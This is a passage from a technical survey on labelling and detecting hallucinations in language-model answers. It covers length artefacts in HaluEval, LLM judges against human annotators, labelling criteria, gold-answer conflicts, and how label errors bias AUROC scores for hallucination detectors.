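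The false answers are also easy to recognise by their length, without checking whether they are true. ChatGPT was allowed to make them about five words longer than the right answer, and it tended to write more than HotpotQA's crowd workers had. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that the false answers average 66 characters and the right ones 14. About 90% of the right answers have fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. A rule that calls every answer of 25 characters or more a hallucination would be right about 92% of the time on an equal mix. When Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether answers from such a mix were hallucinated, it was right 62.6% of the time. They suggested that the task was hard because the false answers looked so much like the true ones, but length alone separates most of them.

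*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) excludes HaluEval from its tests because people wrote the right answers and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones, so a detector with a high score may be recognising ChatGPT's style. Choosing the shorter of the two answers is right 95.9% of the time. A simple program given only the words an answer contains, with no access to the question or to any model, separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.966.

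Even with matched lengths and styles, HaluEval's false answers would differ from natural errors, which can result from gaps in a model's knowledge. When a model answers "baseball" because it has no information about Masahito Noto, its probabilities and internal activity may show signs of that gap. But ChatGPT had been given the right answer when it wrote "Labour Party", so the false answer isn't evidence of which facts ChatGPT lacks, let alone of what another model that only reads the answer knows. HaluEval also can't be used to find which questions models tend to get wrong, because every question in it has a false answer.

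Some researchers keep a dataset's questions but have models write their own answers. *CHORD* (2026), a study of detection across several models, has the models answer HaluEval's questions from the accompanying text without seeing the stored false answer. The researchers use that answer only afterwards, to help identify replies that are fluent but inconsistent with the text. The errors are therefore the models' own, but "hallucination" in this study means a departure from the supplied text, and the researchers again have to decide whether a freely worded reply matches a stored one.

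## Labelling by language-model judges and by people

String matching can reject "Salma Hayek" because "Pinault" is missing, or accept "It was Green River, not Malfunkshun" because it contains the correct answer, "Malfunkshun". A person or a capable language model would rarely make these mistakes, so many researchers use a language model as a judge and check some of its labels by hand. This solves most of the wording problems, but the labels depend on how the judge's prompt defines a hallucination.

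### How a judge works

For each answer, the researchers send the judge a prompt containing instructions, the question, the gold answer and the model's answer, and the judge must choose from a fixed set of verdicts. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, asked for one word, "correct" or "incorrect". *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, adds a third verdict for refusals. For questions with a single answer, its prompt tells the judge to accept synonyms of the gold answer but to mark a reply that offers several candidates, such as "X or Y", as incorrect. A human annotator following the same guidelines agreed with the judge on 98% of a sample of replies to these questions.

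Some prompts have the judge check only whether the model's answer matches the gold answer, not whether it is true. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) uses such a prompt, with Qwen2.5-32B labelling the training questions and Llama-3.1-70B labelling the test questions. A detector therefore can't get a better score by learning mistakes that only one judge makes, although it could still learn mistakes that both make.

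### Two meanings of "hallucinated"

A judge also needs a rule for answers that say more than the gold answer does. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two criteria, which they call *reference faithfulness* and *factual correctness*. Let *a* be the model's answer, *R* the gold answer or answers, and *c* any single claim in *a*. A value of 1 means "hallucinated":

*y*_faith(*a*, *R*) = 1 if, for some claim *c*, *R* does not support *c*; otherwise 0.

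*y*_fact(*a*, *R*) = 1 if, for some claim *c*, *R* contradicts *c*, or *c* is specific, checkable and false; otherwise 0.

The difference is that a gold answer can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. Take the HotpotQA question about the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died, for which the gold answer is "Malfunkshun":

| Reply | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
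|---|---|---|
| Malfunkshun | Not hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| Malfunkshun, who recorded *Return to Olympus* | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| Malfunkshun, a band from Texas | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Green River | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| A rock band from Washington state | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| I do not know | Not hallucinated | Not hallucinated |

The second reply is right and the album it mentions is real, so its faithfulness label is a false positive, like the one for the reply that named Masahito Noto's club. The third reply names the right band but gives the wrong home state, so the whole answer counts as hallucinated under both rules.

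The fifth reply is true but does not answer the question. Under the factual correctness criterion, neither such a reply nor a refusal counts as a hallucination. A reply labelled "not hallucinated" is therefore not necessarily a correct answer, and hallucination rates based on this criterion are not comparable with those from studies that count refusals as wrong.

Neither criterion corrects for a wrong gold answer. If the gold answer for Buddy Hield's team is still "Sacramento Kings", a model's answer that names his current team contradicts the gold answer, and both formulas give 1.

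### Nine hundred answers labelled by hand

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the criterion matters using 300 questions, split almost equally between TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered every question, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled all the answers for factual correctness, looking up claims that the gold answer did not settle. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them.

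The two people agreed on 271 of those 300, or 90.3%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the two sets of labels agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each annotator had given out the same number of each label at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The two people had a kappa of 0.808, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.729 to 0.879. On HotpotQA they disagreed about only six of 102 answers.

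The main annotator found hallucinations in 72.3% of the answers to HotpotQA questions, compared with 30.3% for TriviaQA and 30.6% for TruthfulQA.

Seven language models then judged the 900 answers. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the gold answer does not support or that it contradicts, and said not to use outside knowledge. Another used the factual-correctness rule and stated that information missing from the gold answer is not the same as information that the gold answer contradicts. The table gives kappa with the main annotator for four of the judges:

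| Judge | Criterion in the prompt | Llama-3-8B's answers | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual correctness | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | Faithfulness | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5-mini | Factual correctness | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual correctness | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
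| Llama-3-8B | Faithfulness | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | Factual correctness | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The kappa of 0.02 shows why simple agreement can mislead. GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of Mistral's 300 answers as hallucinated, while the annotator labelled 153. They agreed on 156 answers, or 52%. A judge that assigned 297 "hallucinated" labels at random would agree with the annotator on about 51% (0.99 × 0.51 + 0.01 × 0.49), so kappa is close to zero.

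Across all three models, GPT-5.4 labelled 76% of the acceptable answers as hallucinated under the faithfulness prompt and 15% under the factual-correctness prompt. Claude Opus 4.7's labels changed much less because it had mostly accepted true additions even under the faithfulness prompt. GPT-5.4 was arguably following that prompt more closely, so its low score does not make it the weaker judge. The researchers do not know why the two judges treated the same instructions so differently. Readers can learn little from a statement that GPT-5.4 labelled the answers unless the paper also prints the prompt.

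### Why the prompt made such a difference

The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and laid out as a series of yes/no questions, which could have improved the labels by itself. To rule this out, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short version of it and a long, structured version of the faithfulness prompt, and GPT-5-mini judged all 900 answers again:

| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
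|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | κ = 0.41 | κ = 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | κ = 0.71 | κ = 0.74 |

Changing the criterion raised kappa by at least 0.3 for both lengths. Adding structure barely changed kappa for the factual-correctness prompt and lowered it for the faithfulness prompt. A researcher can therefore get most of the benefit by adding one sentence to specify that true information absent from the gold answer is not a hallucination.

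A second experiment tested whether added details caused the false positive labels. The researchers took 140 answers that both people had accepted and used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to delete everything except the part that answered the question, without adding or changing any words. After a check by hand, 138 pairs remained, and the average length had fallen from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, labelled 52.9% of the full answers as hallucinated but only 23.2% of the shortened ones. Added detail was therefore a major cause of the false positives, but removing most of it did not eliminate them.

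The improvement also appears on HotpotQA alone. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, changing to the factual-correctness prompt raised kappa from 0.71 to 0.82 for Llama's answers, from 0.58 to 0.71 for Gemma's and from 0.15 to 0.56 for Mistral's. The gains for Llama and Gemma are smaller than on TriviaQA, where kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.81 and from 0.54 to 0.82. This is probably because most of the HotpotQA answers were wrong, which left fewer correct answers for the faithfulness prompt to mislabel. Each of these figures comes from only about 100 answers.

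### String matching and entailment on the same answers

The 900 human labels can also be used to test ROUGE-L. The threshold that best matched the main annotator's labels was 0.06 for Llama's answers, 0.07 for Gemma's and 0.03 for Mistral's, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5. These thresholds are low because the models' answers are long, which lowers their ROUGE-L scores. A reply that contains a one-word gold answer can have up to 27 words and still score above 0.07, or up to 65 and still score above 0.03.

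At such low thresholds, ROUGE-L accepts many wrong answers because they share a word or two with the gold answer. ROUGE-L made 89 errors in labelling Mistral's answers, and 83 of them were false negatives. Its kappa against the human labels was between 0.40 and 0.48, even though the researchers had used those same labels to choose the thresholds.

They also tried an *entailment* model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. They labelled an answer as hallucinated if its estimated probability of following from the gold answer was below 0.5. This strict form of the faithfulness rule labelled 468 of the 499 acceptable answers as hallucinated. The other six of its 474 errors were false negative labels. Even with the best threshold, the model's kappa did not exceed 0.40.

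### How far these results go

The factual-correctness prompt follows the annotators' guidelines, so some of the gain in agreement comes from the experiment's design. If the annotators had labelled for faithfulness, the other prompt might have done better. The results show that the two criteria give very different labels and that the prompt can move judges from one to the other, but not that factual correctness is the right aim for every study.

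The comparison also treats one person's labels as correct. The second annotator disagreed with about one in ten of them, so the judge was probably right in some cases counted as its errors. The best judges' kappa of almost 0.8 is close to the agreement between the two annotators, and a judge could hardly score much higher against labels of this quality.

All the answers came from models with seven to nine billion parameters that were not told to be brief, and more than a quarter of the answers were cut off at the length limit. The three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Researchers who ask for short answers should therefore get more reliable labels, and fewer added details that lead to different labels under the two criteria. The study did not include PopQA, but PopQA's gold answers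 are just as short, so the same problem is likely to arise there.

### High agreement can hide one-sided errors

Thakur and colleagues chose TriviaQA because short, well-worded trivia questions are about the easiest material to judge. They had nine models answer 400 questions, then labelled the answers with eleven language models and two string-matching rules. Individual human judges agreed with the human majority verdict 98.5% of the time. The best language-model judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, came close to people. They scored up to 0.88 on Scott's pi, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, compared with 0.96 for people.

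Some language-model judges agreed with people on more than 90% of answers but gave a model an accuracy more than ten percentage points away from the human figure. This can happen when most of a judge's errors go in the same direction.

Most of the judges in that study were too lenient when uncertain. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were incomplete, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers. Some weaker judges accepted the word "Sure" as an answer to many questions. Others occasionally rejected an exact copy of a gold answer.

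A later study found the opposite bias. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on legal questions, compared a judge's labels for GPT-4o's answers with human ones:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers. It marked 37.9% of the answers incorrect, but people accepted about 28% of those (10.8% of all answers). People rejected fewer than 2% of the answers it marked correct. According to the researchers, the judge tended to reject answers that were consistent with the gold answer but less specific. In a hallucination study that relied on these labels, more than a quarter of the supposed errors would be correct answers.

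How strict a judge is varies with the model, the prompt and the material, so an agreement figure from one study is a poor guide to how reliable another study's labels are, even when both used the same judge.

### When the judge and the gold answer disagree

What a judge learned in training can conflict with the gold answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested which one decides the label by giving judges false gold answers. In one question about a goalkeeper, the gold answer "Gianluigi Buffon" was replaced with either a random person from the dataset or a plausible alternative, the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The judge then compared two replies with the false gold answer, one naming Buffon and one naming the replacement. It was told to go by the gold answer it was given, so it should have accepted the replacement and rejected Buffon.

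The table gives the share of PopQA verdicts that followed the gold answer:

| Judge | True gold answer | Random replacement | True gold answer | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 70.9% | 97.8% | 87.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.2% | 85.7% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 99.5% | 86.5% | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 99.7% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

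(The first two columns of results come from one set of questions and the last two from another.)

Most judges were much more likely to ignore the gold answer when it had been replaced with an absurd answer than with a plausible one. The results for plausible replacements are probably the better guide to how judges would behave on PopQA, where errors tend to come from leaving out co-producers or confusing people with the same name. HotpotQA also has some absurd gold answers, such as "Buffalo" for a question about a river. Larger models were not consistently better at following the gold answer, but GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen nearly always followed it.

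Lee and colleagues treat any departure from the gold answer as an error, though in hallucination research a judge that ignores a wrong gold answer may give the right label. But two judges can then label the same answer differently, and a reader cannot tell which labels came from the dataset and which from the judge's memory. GPT-5 would mostly reproduce the dataset's mistakes, while GPT-4o would correct some of them.

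The effect also depends on how famous the false answer is. Judges ignored the gold answer much more often when the researchers inserted a very well-known person, such as Elizabeth II, than when they inserted an obscure one. The judges presumably had enough information about Elizabeth II to rule her out.

In a further test on Natural Questions, the researchers selected questions that the judge had answered differently from the gold answer, then replaced the gold answer with the judge's own. The judge was about equally accurate whichever answer it was given as the reference. So even when a judge would have answered a question wrongly, it could usually still compare a reply with the gold answer. This is reassuring for PopQA's questions about rare subjects, which few judges could answer themselves.

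The gold answer does not help a judge check details the answer does not mention. If a reply names the right director of an obscure film but adds the wrong year, a judge applying factual correctness will probably accept the mistake unless it can recall the correct year. This may partly explain why small judges did badly in the study by Valjakka and colleagues. With the factual-correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B accepted 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers, although it had passed a test of six simple cases that covered the same rules. It could also have been lenient, and the study does not separate the two explanations.

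Changing the prompt only partly prevents judges from ignoring the gold answer. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o more firmly to follow the gold answer, the drop in accuracy from random replacements on PopQA shrank from 27 percentage points to 19. Having GPT-4o reason in writing first reduced the drop to 16. But on SciQ, a set of science questions, written reasoning increased the drop from 49 points to 66.

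Some researchers deliberately let the judge use its own knowledge. The prompt in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) includes a "world knowledge override", to be used sparingly. The judge correctly labelled 92% of the short answers in a hand-checked sample. Allowing an override is reasonable if the aim is to measure factual correctness, but readers need to know about it because the gold answers no longer fully determine the labels.

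### Judges that mark their own answers

Using one model both to answer the questions and to judge the answers is cheaper, but the model may favour its own answers, as earlier research found when models compared texts by quality. Giving the judge a gold answer seems to reduce this problem. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference when judges had one, and models could accurately judge answers to questions they had answered wrongly themselves.

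The results from Valjakka and colleagues are similar, though they rely on only two small models. With the factual-correctness prompt, Gemma-2-9B missed 33% of the hallucinations in its own answers, 28% of those in Llama's and 40% of those in Mistral's. Qwen2.5-7B, which had written none of the answers, missed 31% of Gemma's, so Gemma missed barely more of its own hallucinations than an outside judge did. Llama-3-8B judged all three models' answers poorly, missing 63% of the hallucinations in its own, 51% of those in Gemma's and 76% of those in Mistral's.

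These results cover only whether a judge is more lenient towards its own answers. Errors in added details remain a risk. For example, a model that has learned a wrong date may include it in an answer and then accept it when judging. Using a judge from another model family makes this less likely and adds little expense when the answers are short.

### Checking a judge by hand

Because judges vary so much, each study needs to compare some of its judge's labels with human labels. The first step is to write down the labelling criterion, including how to treat refusals, partial answers and extra information that is true. The annotators and the judge should use the same rules, or the comparison will measure the difference between the rules.

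Researchers who adjust the judge's prompt after reading its mistakes need a fresh sample for the final check, because the prompt will look better on the answers used to tune it than on others. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), which measures faithfulness to supplied data, used 540 hand-labelled texts to tune its judge's prompt and kept another 108 for evaluation. The annotators could not see the judge's first scores or which model had written each text, so neither could influence their labels.

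The sample has to be random and should preferably include only one answer per question. Three models' answers to the same question share a gold answer, and if that is wrong, all three labels may be wrong. A sample of 300 answers to 100 questions therefore provides less information than one answer to each of 300 questions.

The number of checks determines how precisely the researchers can estimate the judge's error rate. If they find errors in a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen labels, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

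*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, reports that its judge agreed with people on 92.67% of 300 answers, which is 22 errors and a rate of 7.3%. The formula gives 0.073 ± 0.029. With the same error rate and other sample sizes, the intervals would be:

| Labels checked | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2% to 12.4% |
| 200 | 3.7% to 10.9% |
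| 300 | 4.4% to 10.3% |
| 1,000 | 5.7% to 8.9% |

Two or three hundred checks are enough to show that a judge is roughly 93% accurate and not 80%, but too few to choose between judges with error rates of 6% and 8%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many checks. If a person checks 50 labels and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 6%. The formula above fails in that case because it gives an interval of zero width, but a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3/*n*.

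Researchers should also report false positive and false negative labels separately, because an overall error rate is not enough, as the legal example showed. A simple random sample may contain too few labels of one kind. If a model answers about 22% of PopQA questions correctly, as Qwen3.5-9B did, 300 random answers will include only about 66 that the judge marks "correct". Researchers can instead check 150 answers that the judge marked "correct" and 150 that it marked "incorrect". *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) similarly balanced its samples by one judge's verdicts.

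The overall error rate is then the average of the rates for the two labels, weighted by each label's share of the dataset. Suppose nine of the 150 "hallucinated" labels checked are wrong (6%) and 15 of the 150 "correct" ones are (10%). The plain average is 8%, but 78% of all labels are "hallucinated", so the estimated error rate for the whole dataset is 0.78 × 6% + 0.22 × 10%, or 6.9%. Each separate rate is less certain than an overall rate from 300 random checks would be, with intervals of about 2% to 10% for the "hallucinated" labels and 5% to 15% for the "correct" ones.

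The choice of annotator can matter as much as the sample size. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of claims and with the other on 94.1%. The two people labelled mostly different claims, which may account for some of the gap, but the first was also more willing to accept borderline claims that GPT-5.2 rejected as overstated. At least part of the sample therefore needs a second annotator. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of 54 judges, had three people label each of its 1,994 answers, which is not feasible for most studies. Having a second person label 100 of 300 answers would at least show whether the written rules are clear.

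Annotators also need a way to mark the gold answer as wrong or ambiguous. If they only compare the two texts, they will agree with the judge that "Elizabeth Avellan" does not match "Robert Rodriguez", and the false positive label for the producer of *The Faculty* will pass the check. To find such cases, they have to look up the facts, which takes much longer than comparing two short texts. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 29% of the HotpotQA questions they sampled, so a check without this step could make the judge look very accurate on that dataset and still miss a large share of the bad labels.

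## Testing hallucination detectors on the labels, and what wrong labels do to the scores

Wrong labels can distort a detector's AUROC and, if the detector learns from labelled examples, its training. Most detectors use either the model's internal activity, differences between several of its replies, or the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote.

### Classifiers on internal activations

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a *hidden state* for every token, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that the next layer takes as input. If these numbers differ in a regular way between correct and wrong answers, a simple program called a *probe* can learn the difference from labelled examples.

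*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) sets out the basic version. The researchers pick one layer and one token and take its hidden state, *u*. The probe multiplies each number in *u* by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P(hallucinated) = σ(*w* · *u*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the weights *w* to make the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged.

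Probes differ mainly in which hidden states they use. Some use the state just before the model starts its answer, so they can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question wrong. Others run after the answer is complete. The probes in *PARALLAX* (2026) combine the states of the reply's tokens at four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way through the model.

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, take the hidden states at the end of the question (*h*_Q) and at the end of the answer (*h*_A). They then remove the part of *h*_A that points in the same direction as *h*_Q:

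*v* = *h*_A − (*h*_A · *h*_Q / |*h*_Q|²) *h*_Q.

The removed part should mostly reflect the question's subject, so *v* should depend more on the answer itself. Their detector QAOD feeds both *v* and *h*_Q into a small neural network. They compared it with other detectors on four models with between 2 and 30 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC over the four models:

| Detector | Evidence | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
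|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.52–0.74 | 0.57–0.67 |
| SINdex | Disagreement among ten replies | 0.66–0.80 | 0.74–0.78 |
| SAPLMA | Activations | 0.83–0.87 | 0.74–0.79 |
| QAOD | Activations | 0.90–0.92 | 0.78–0.83 |

These tests included neither PopQA nor HotpotQA. The comparison favours the two activation detectors, because they were trained on labelled answers to the same kinds of question, while perplexity and SINdex need no training. A trained detector can also learn the labelling rule's mistakes.

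### Disagreement among sampled answers

The simplest disagreement scores count how many different answers a model gives, so they can count one answer several times if the model words it in several ways. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues used in a 2024 *Nature* paper, addresses this by grouping the replies by meaning.

Suppose a model answers HotpotQA's Mother Love Bone question ten times. It replies "Malfunkshun" three times, "He sang in Malfunkshun" three times and "Green River" four times. An entailment model checks each pair of replies and puts two in the same group if each follows from the other. This should leave two groups, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The score is

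SE = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of group *i*. Here it is 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten replies meant the same thing and 2.30 if all ten meant something different. Counting the three wordings separately would give 1.09, which overstates the model's uncertainty.

One way to estimate the shares is to count replies. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which is to add up the probabilities the model assigned to the different replies in each group. Long replies have lower probabilities, so this method can make the score depend on length.

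The disagreement score that Darshan and colleagues tested on PopQA failed when a model kept repeating the same wrong answer. Grouping answers by meaning cannot help in that case.

### Token probabilities

The cheapest detectors need only one reply and the probability of each token in it. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole reply, which falls as the reply gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a reply of 3 tokens has a probability of 0.73 and one of 30 tokens has a probability of 0.04. *Perplexity* corrects for this by averaging over the *L* tokens:

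perplexity = exp(−(1/*L*) Σ ln *p*ₜ).

Perplexity is 1.11 for both replies. Higher perplexity means the model gave its words lower probability, which detectors treat as a sign of hallucination.

Uncertainty about wording is different from uncertainty about the fact. A model that gives "football" a probability of 0.5 and "soccer" 0.4 may be certain of the sport, but if the 0.4 belongs to "baseball", it is not. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so a detector that uses only probabilities cannot distinguish them. LOS-Net has this limitation because it applies a neural network only to the probabilities of the chosen token and the leading candidates at each step.

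GURI, the detector from Goldshtein and colleagues, also uses the identities of the candidates. It gives each token string a fixed code, a list of random numbers that works like a name tag. A small network combines each code with the token's probability, and a larger one reads the results for the whole reply and estimates the chance that it is factual. On closed-book HotpotQA questions, the AUROCs were:

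| Model | Best simple confidence score | LOS-Net | GURI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.772 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.611 | 0.741 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.609 | 0.805 | 0.864 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 0.642 | 0.701 |

On the three open models, GURI did just as well when the researchers removed the codes of the tokens the model wrote and kept only those of the alternatives it had nearly written, so the useful information was apparently in the alternatives. Codes that reflect the tokens' meaning, taken from another model's vocabulary, worked no better than random codes.

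The labels used for this table came from the containment rule, which mislabels some HotpotQA answers in a particular way. Whether these errors affect the comparison depends on how they relate to a detector's scores.

### Label errors unrelated to the score

An annotator who occasionally presses the wrong key makes errors unrelated to any detector. The mislabelled answers then have the same distribution of scores as other answers with the same true label, so one can calculate the effect on AUROC.

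Let *A* be the AUROC with perfect labels, *a* the share of "hallucinated" labels that are wrong, and *b* the share of "correct" labels that are wrong. AUROC compares a random answer labelled "hallucinated" with a random one labelled "correct", so there are four possible kinds of pair. The numbers are for *A* = 0.85, *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.05:

| Answer labelled "hallucinated" is really | Answer labelled "correct" is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first has the higher score |
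|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | Correct | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 0.76 | *A* = 0.85 |
| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | (1 − *a*)*b* = 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Correct | Correct | *a*(1 − *b*) = 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Correct | Hallucinated | *ab* = 0.01 | 1 − *A* = 0.15 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

measured AUROC = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)*A* + ½(1 − *a*)*b* + ½*a*(1 − *b*) + *ab*(1 − *A*),

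which simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*)(*A* − 0.5).

In the example this is about 0.76, so the wrong labels alone lower the detector's score by almost nine points. The formula is a special case of a result that Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama proved in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019).

Errors of this kind don't change which detector comes first, provided that *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, but they shrink the differences between detectors. Detectors with true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.80 would score 0.76 and 0.73, and a gap of under four points is harder to distinguish from chance than one of five. Santilli and colleagues describe AUROC as noisy but unbiased when errors are unrelated to the score. That is right about the ranking, but the AUROCs all move towards 0.5.

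Researchers who have checked a sample of labels by hand can reverse the calculation:

*A* = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

The result is only as precise as the error rates. In the earlier example, between 2% and 10% of the judge's "hallucinated" labels were wrong, as were between 5% and 15% of its "correct" labels. A measured AUROC of 0.75 would then correspond to a true AUROC between 0.77 and 0.83.

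The formula also sets a ceiling on the measured score. With *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.05, even a perfect detector would score only 0.875. If a detector exceeds the ceiling by more than chance could explain, the label errors must be related to its outputs.

### Label errors that follow the score

Suppose a question set has one-word gold answers, and the labelling rule is ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3. As shown earlier, a correct reply then passes only if it has at most five words. A model gives four correct replies and four wrong ones, with the same lengths in each group:

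| Length of reply | Label of the correct reply | Label of the wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words | Correct | Hallucinated |
| 4 words | Correct | Hallucinated |
| 20 words | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| 40 words | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

A "detector" that counts words and treats longer replies as more suspect has a true AUROC of 0.5 here, because correct and wrong replies are equally long. Under the ROUGE-L labels, however, there are six "hallucinated" and two "correct" replies, which make twelve pairs. The word count gets ten points out of twelve, for an AUROC of 0.83. A third of the "hallucinated" labels are wrong. If those errors had been unrelated to length, the measured AUROC would have stayed at 0.5.

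The same errors would lower the score of a detector that treats short replies as suspect, to 0.17. Santilli and colleagues call this *mutual bias* and prove that it distorts AUROC whenever the same factor influences both the label errors and the detector's scores. Besides length, the factor can be a shared language model, since a model that both labels the answers and forms part of the detector may make the same mistakes in both roles.

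Containment, the usual rule for PopQA, can produce the opposite length bias, since a long wrong reply may include the gold answer by accident and be marked correct. A detector that flags long replies would then look worse than it is.

### The same answers under ROUGE-L and a judge

*The Illusion of Progress* measures how much the choice of labels affects detectors' scores. It tests Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. It does not use PopQA or HotpotQA. Every answer is labelled twice, once by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once by GPT-4o mini acting as a judge.

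In the human check of 200 answers described earlier, people agreed with 73.6% of the judge's "hallucinated" labels, compared with 40% of ROUGE-L's. Both methods caught 95.7% of the answers that people considered hallucinated, so nearly all of ROUGE-L's errors were false positives. One passage of the paper describes ROUGE-L as having high precision, but these figures show that its precision was low. Because of how the researchers chose the sample, neither agreement rate applies to ordinary answers.

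They then tested six detectors. Besides perplexity and semantic entropy, these were length-normalised entropy, which averages the model's uncertainty over the tokens of its sampled replies, and three methods based on hidden states that need no training. Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states differ between replies. Effective rank and LogDet measure how widely they spread within a single reply. The researchers added three baselines that use only length. With no example answers in the prompt, the AUROCs were:

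| Detector | Mistral, NQ-Open: ROUGE-L | Judge | Mistral, average of three datasets: ROUGE-L | Judge | Llama, average of three datasets: ROUGE-L | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.617 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
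| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 0.638 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.678 | 0.544 | 0.545 | 0.520 |
| Length of one reply | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |
| Average length of ten replies | 0.890 | 0.643 | 0.864 | 0.645 | 0.780 | 0.680 |
| Variation in length | 0.516 | 0.512 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.711 | 0.675 |

The paper's headline figure is a "45.9%" fall in perplexity's performance, from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on NQ-Open. That percentage is the 26.8-point drop divided by the lower score; dividing by the starting score would give 31%. Neither percentage means much, because guessing already scores 0.5. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

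Random errors in the ROUGE-L labels cannot explain the high scores in the first column. ROUGE-L labeled 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers correct, while the judge labeled 39.0% correct. If the judge was right, at least 34% of ROUGE-L's "hallucinated" labels were wrong, and random errors at that rate would have limited even a perfect detector to a score of at most 0.83. Six of the nine methods scored higher, including the one that measures only the length of a reply.

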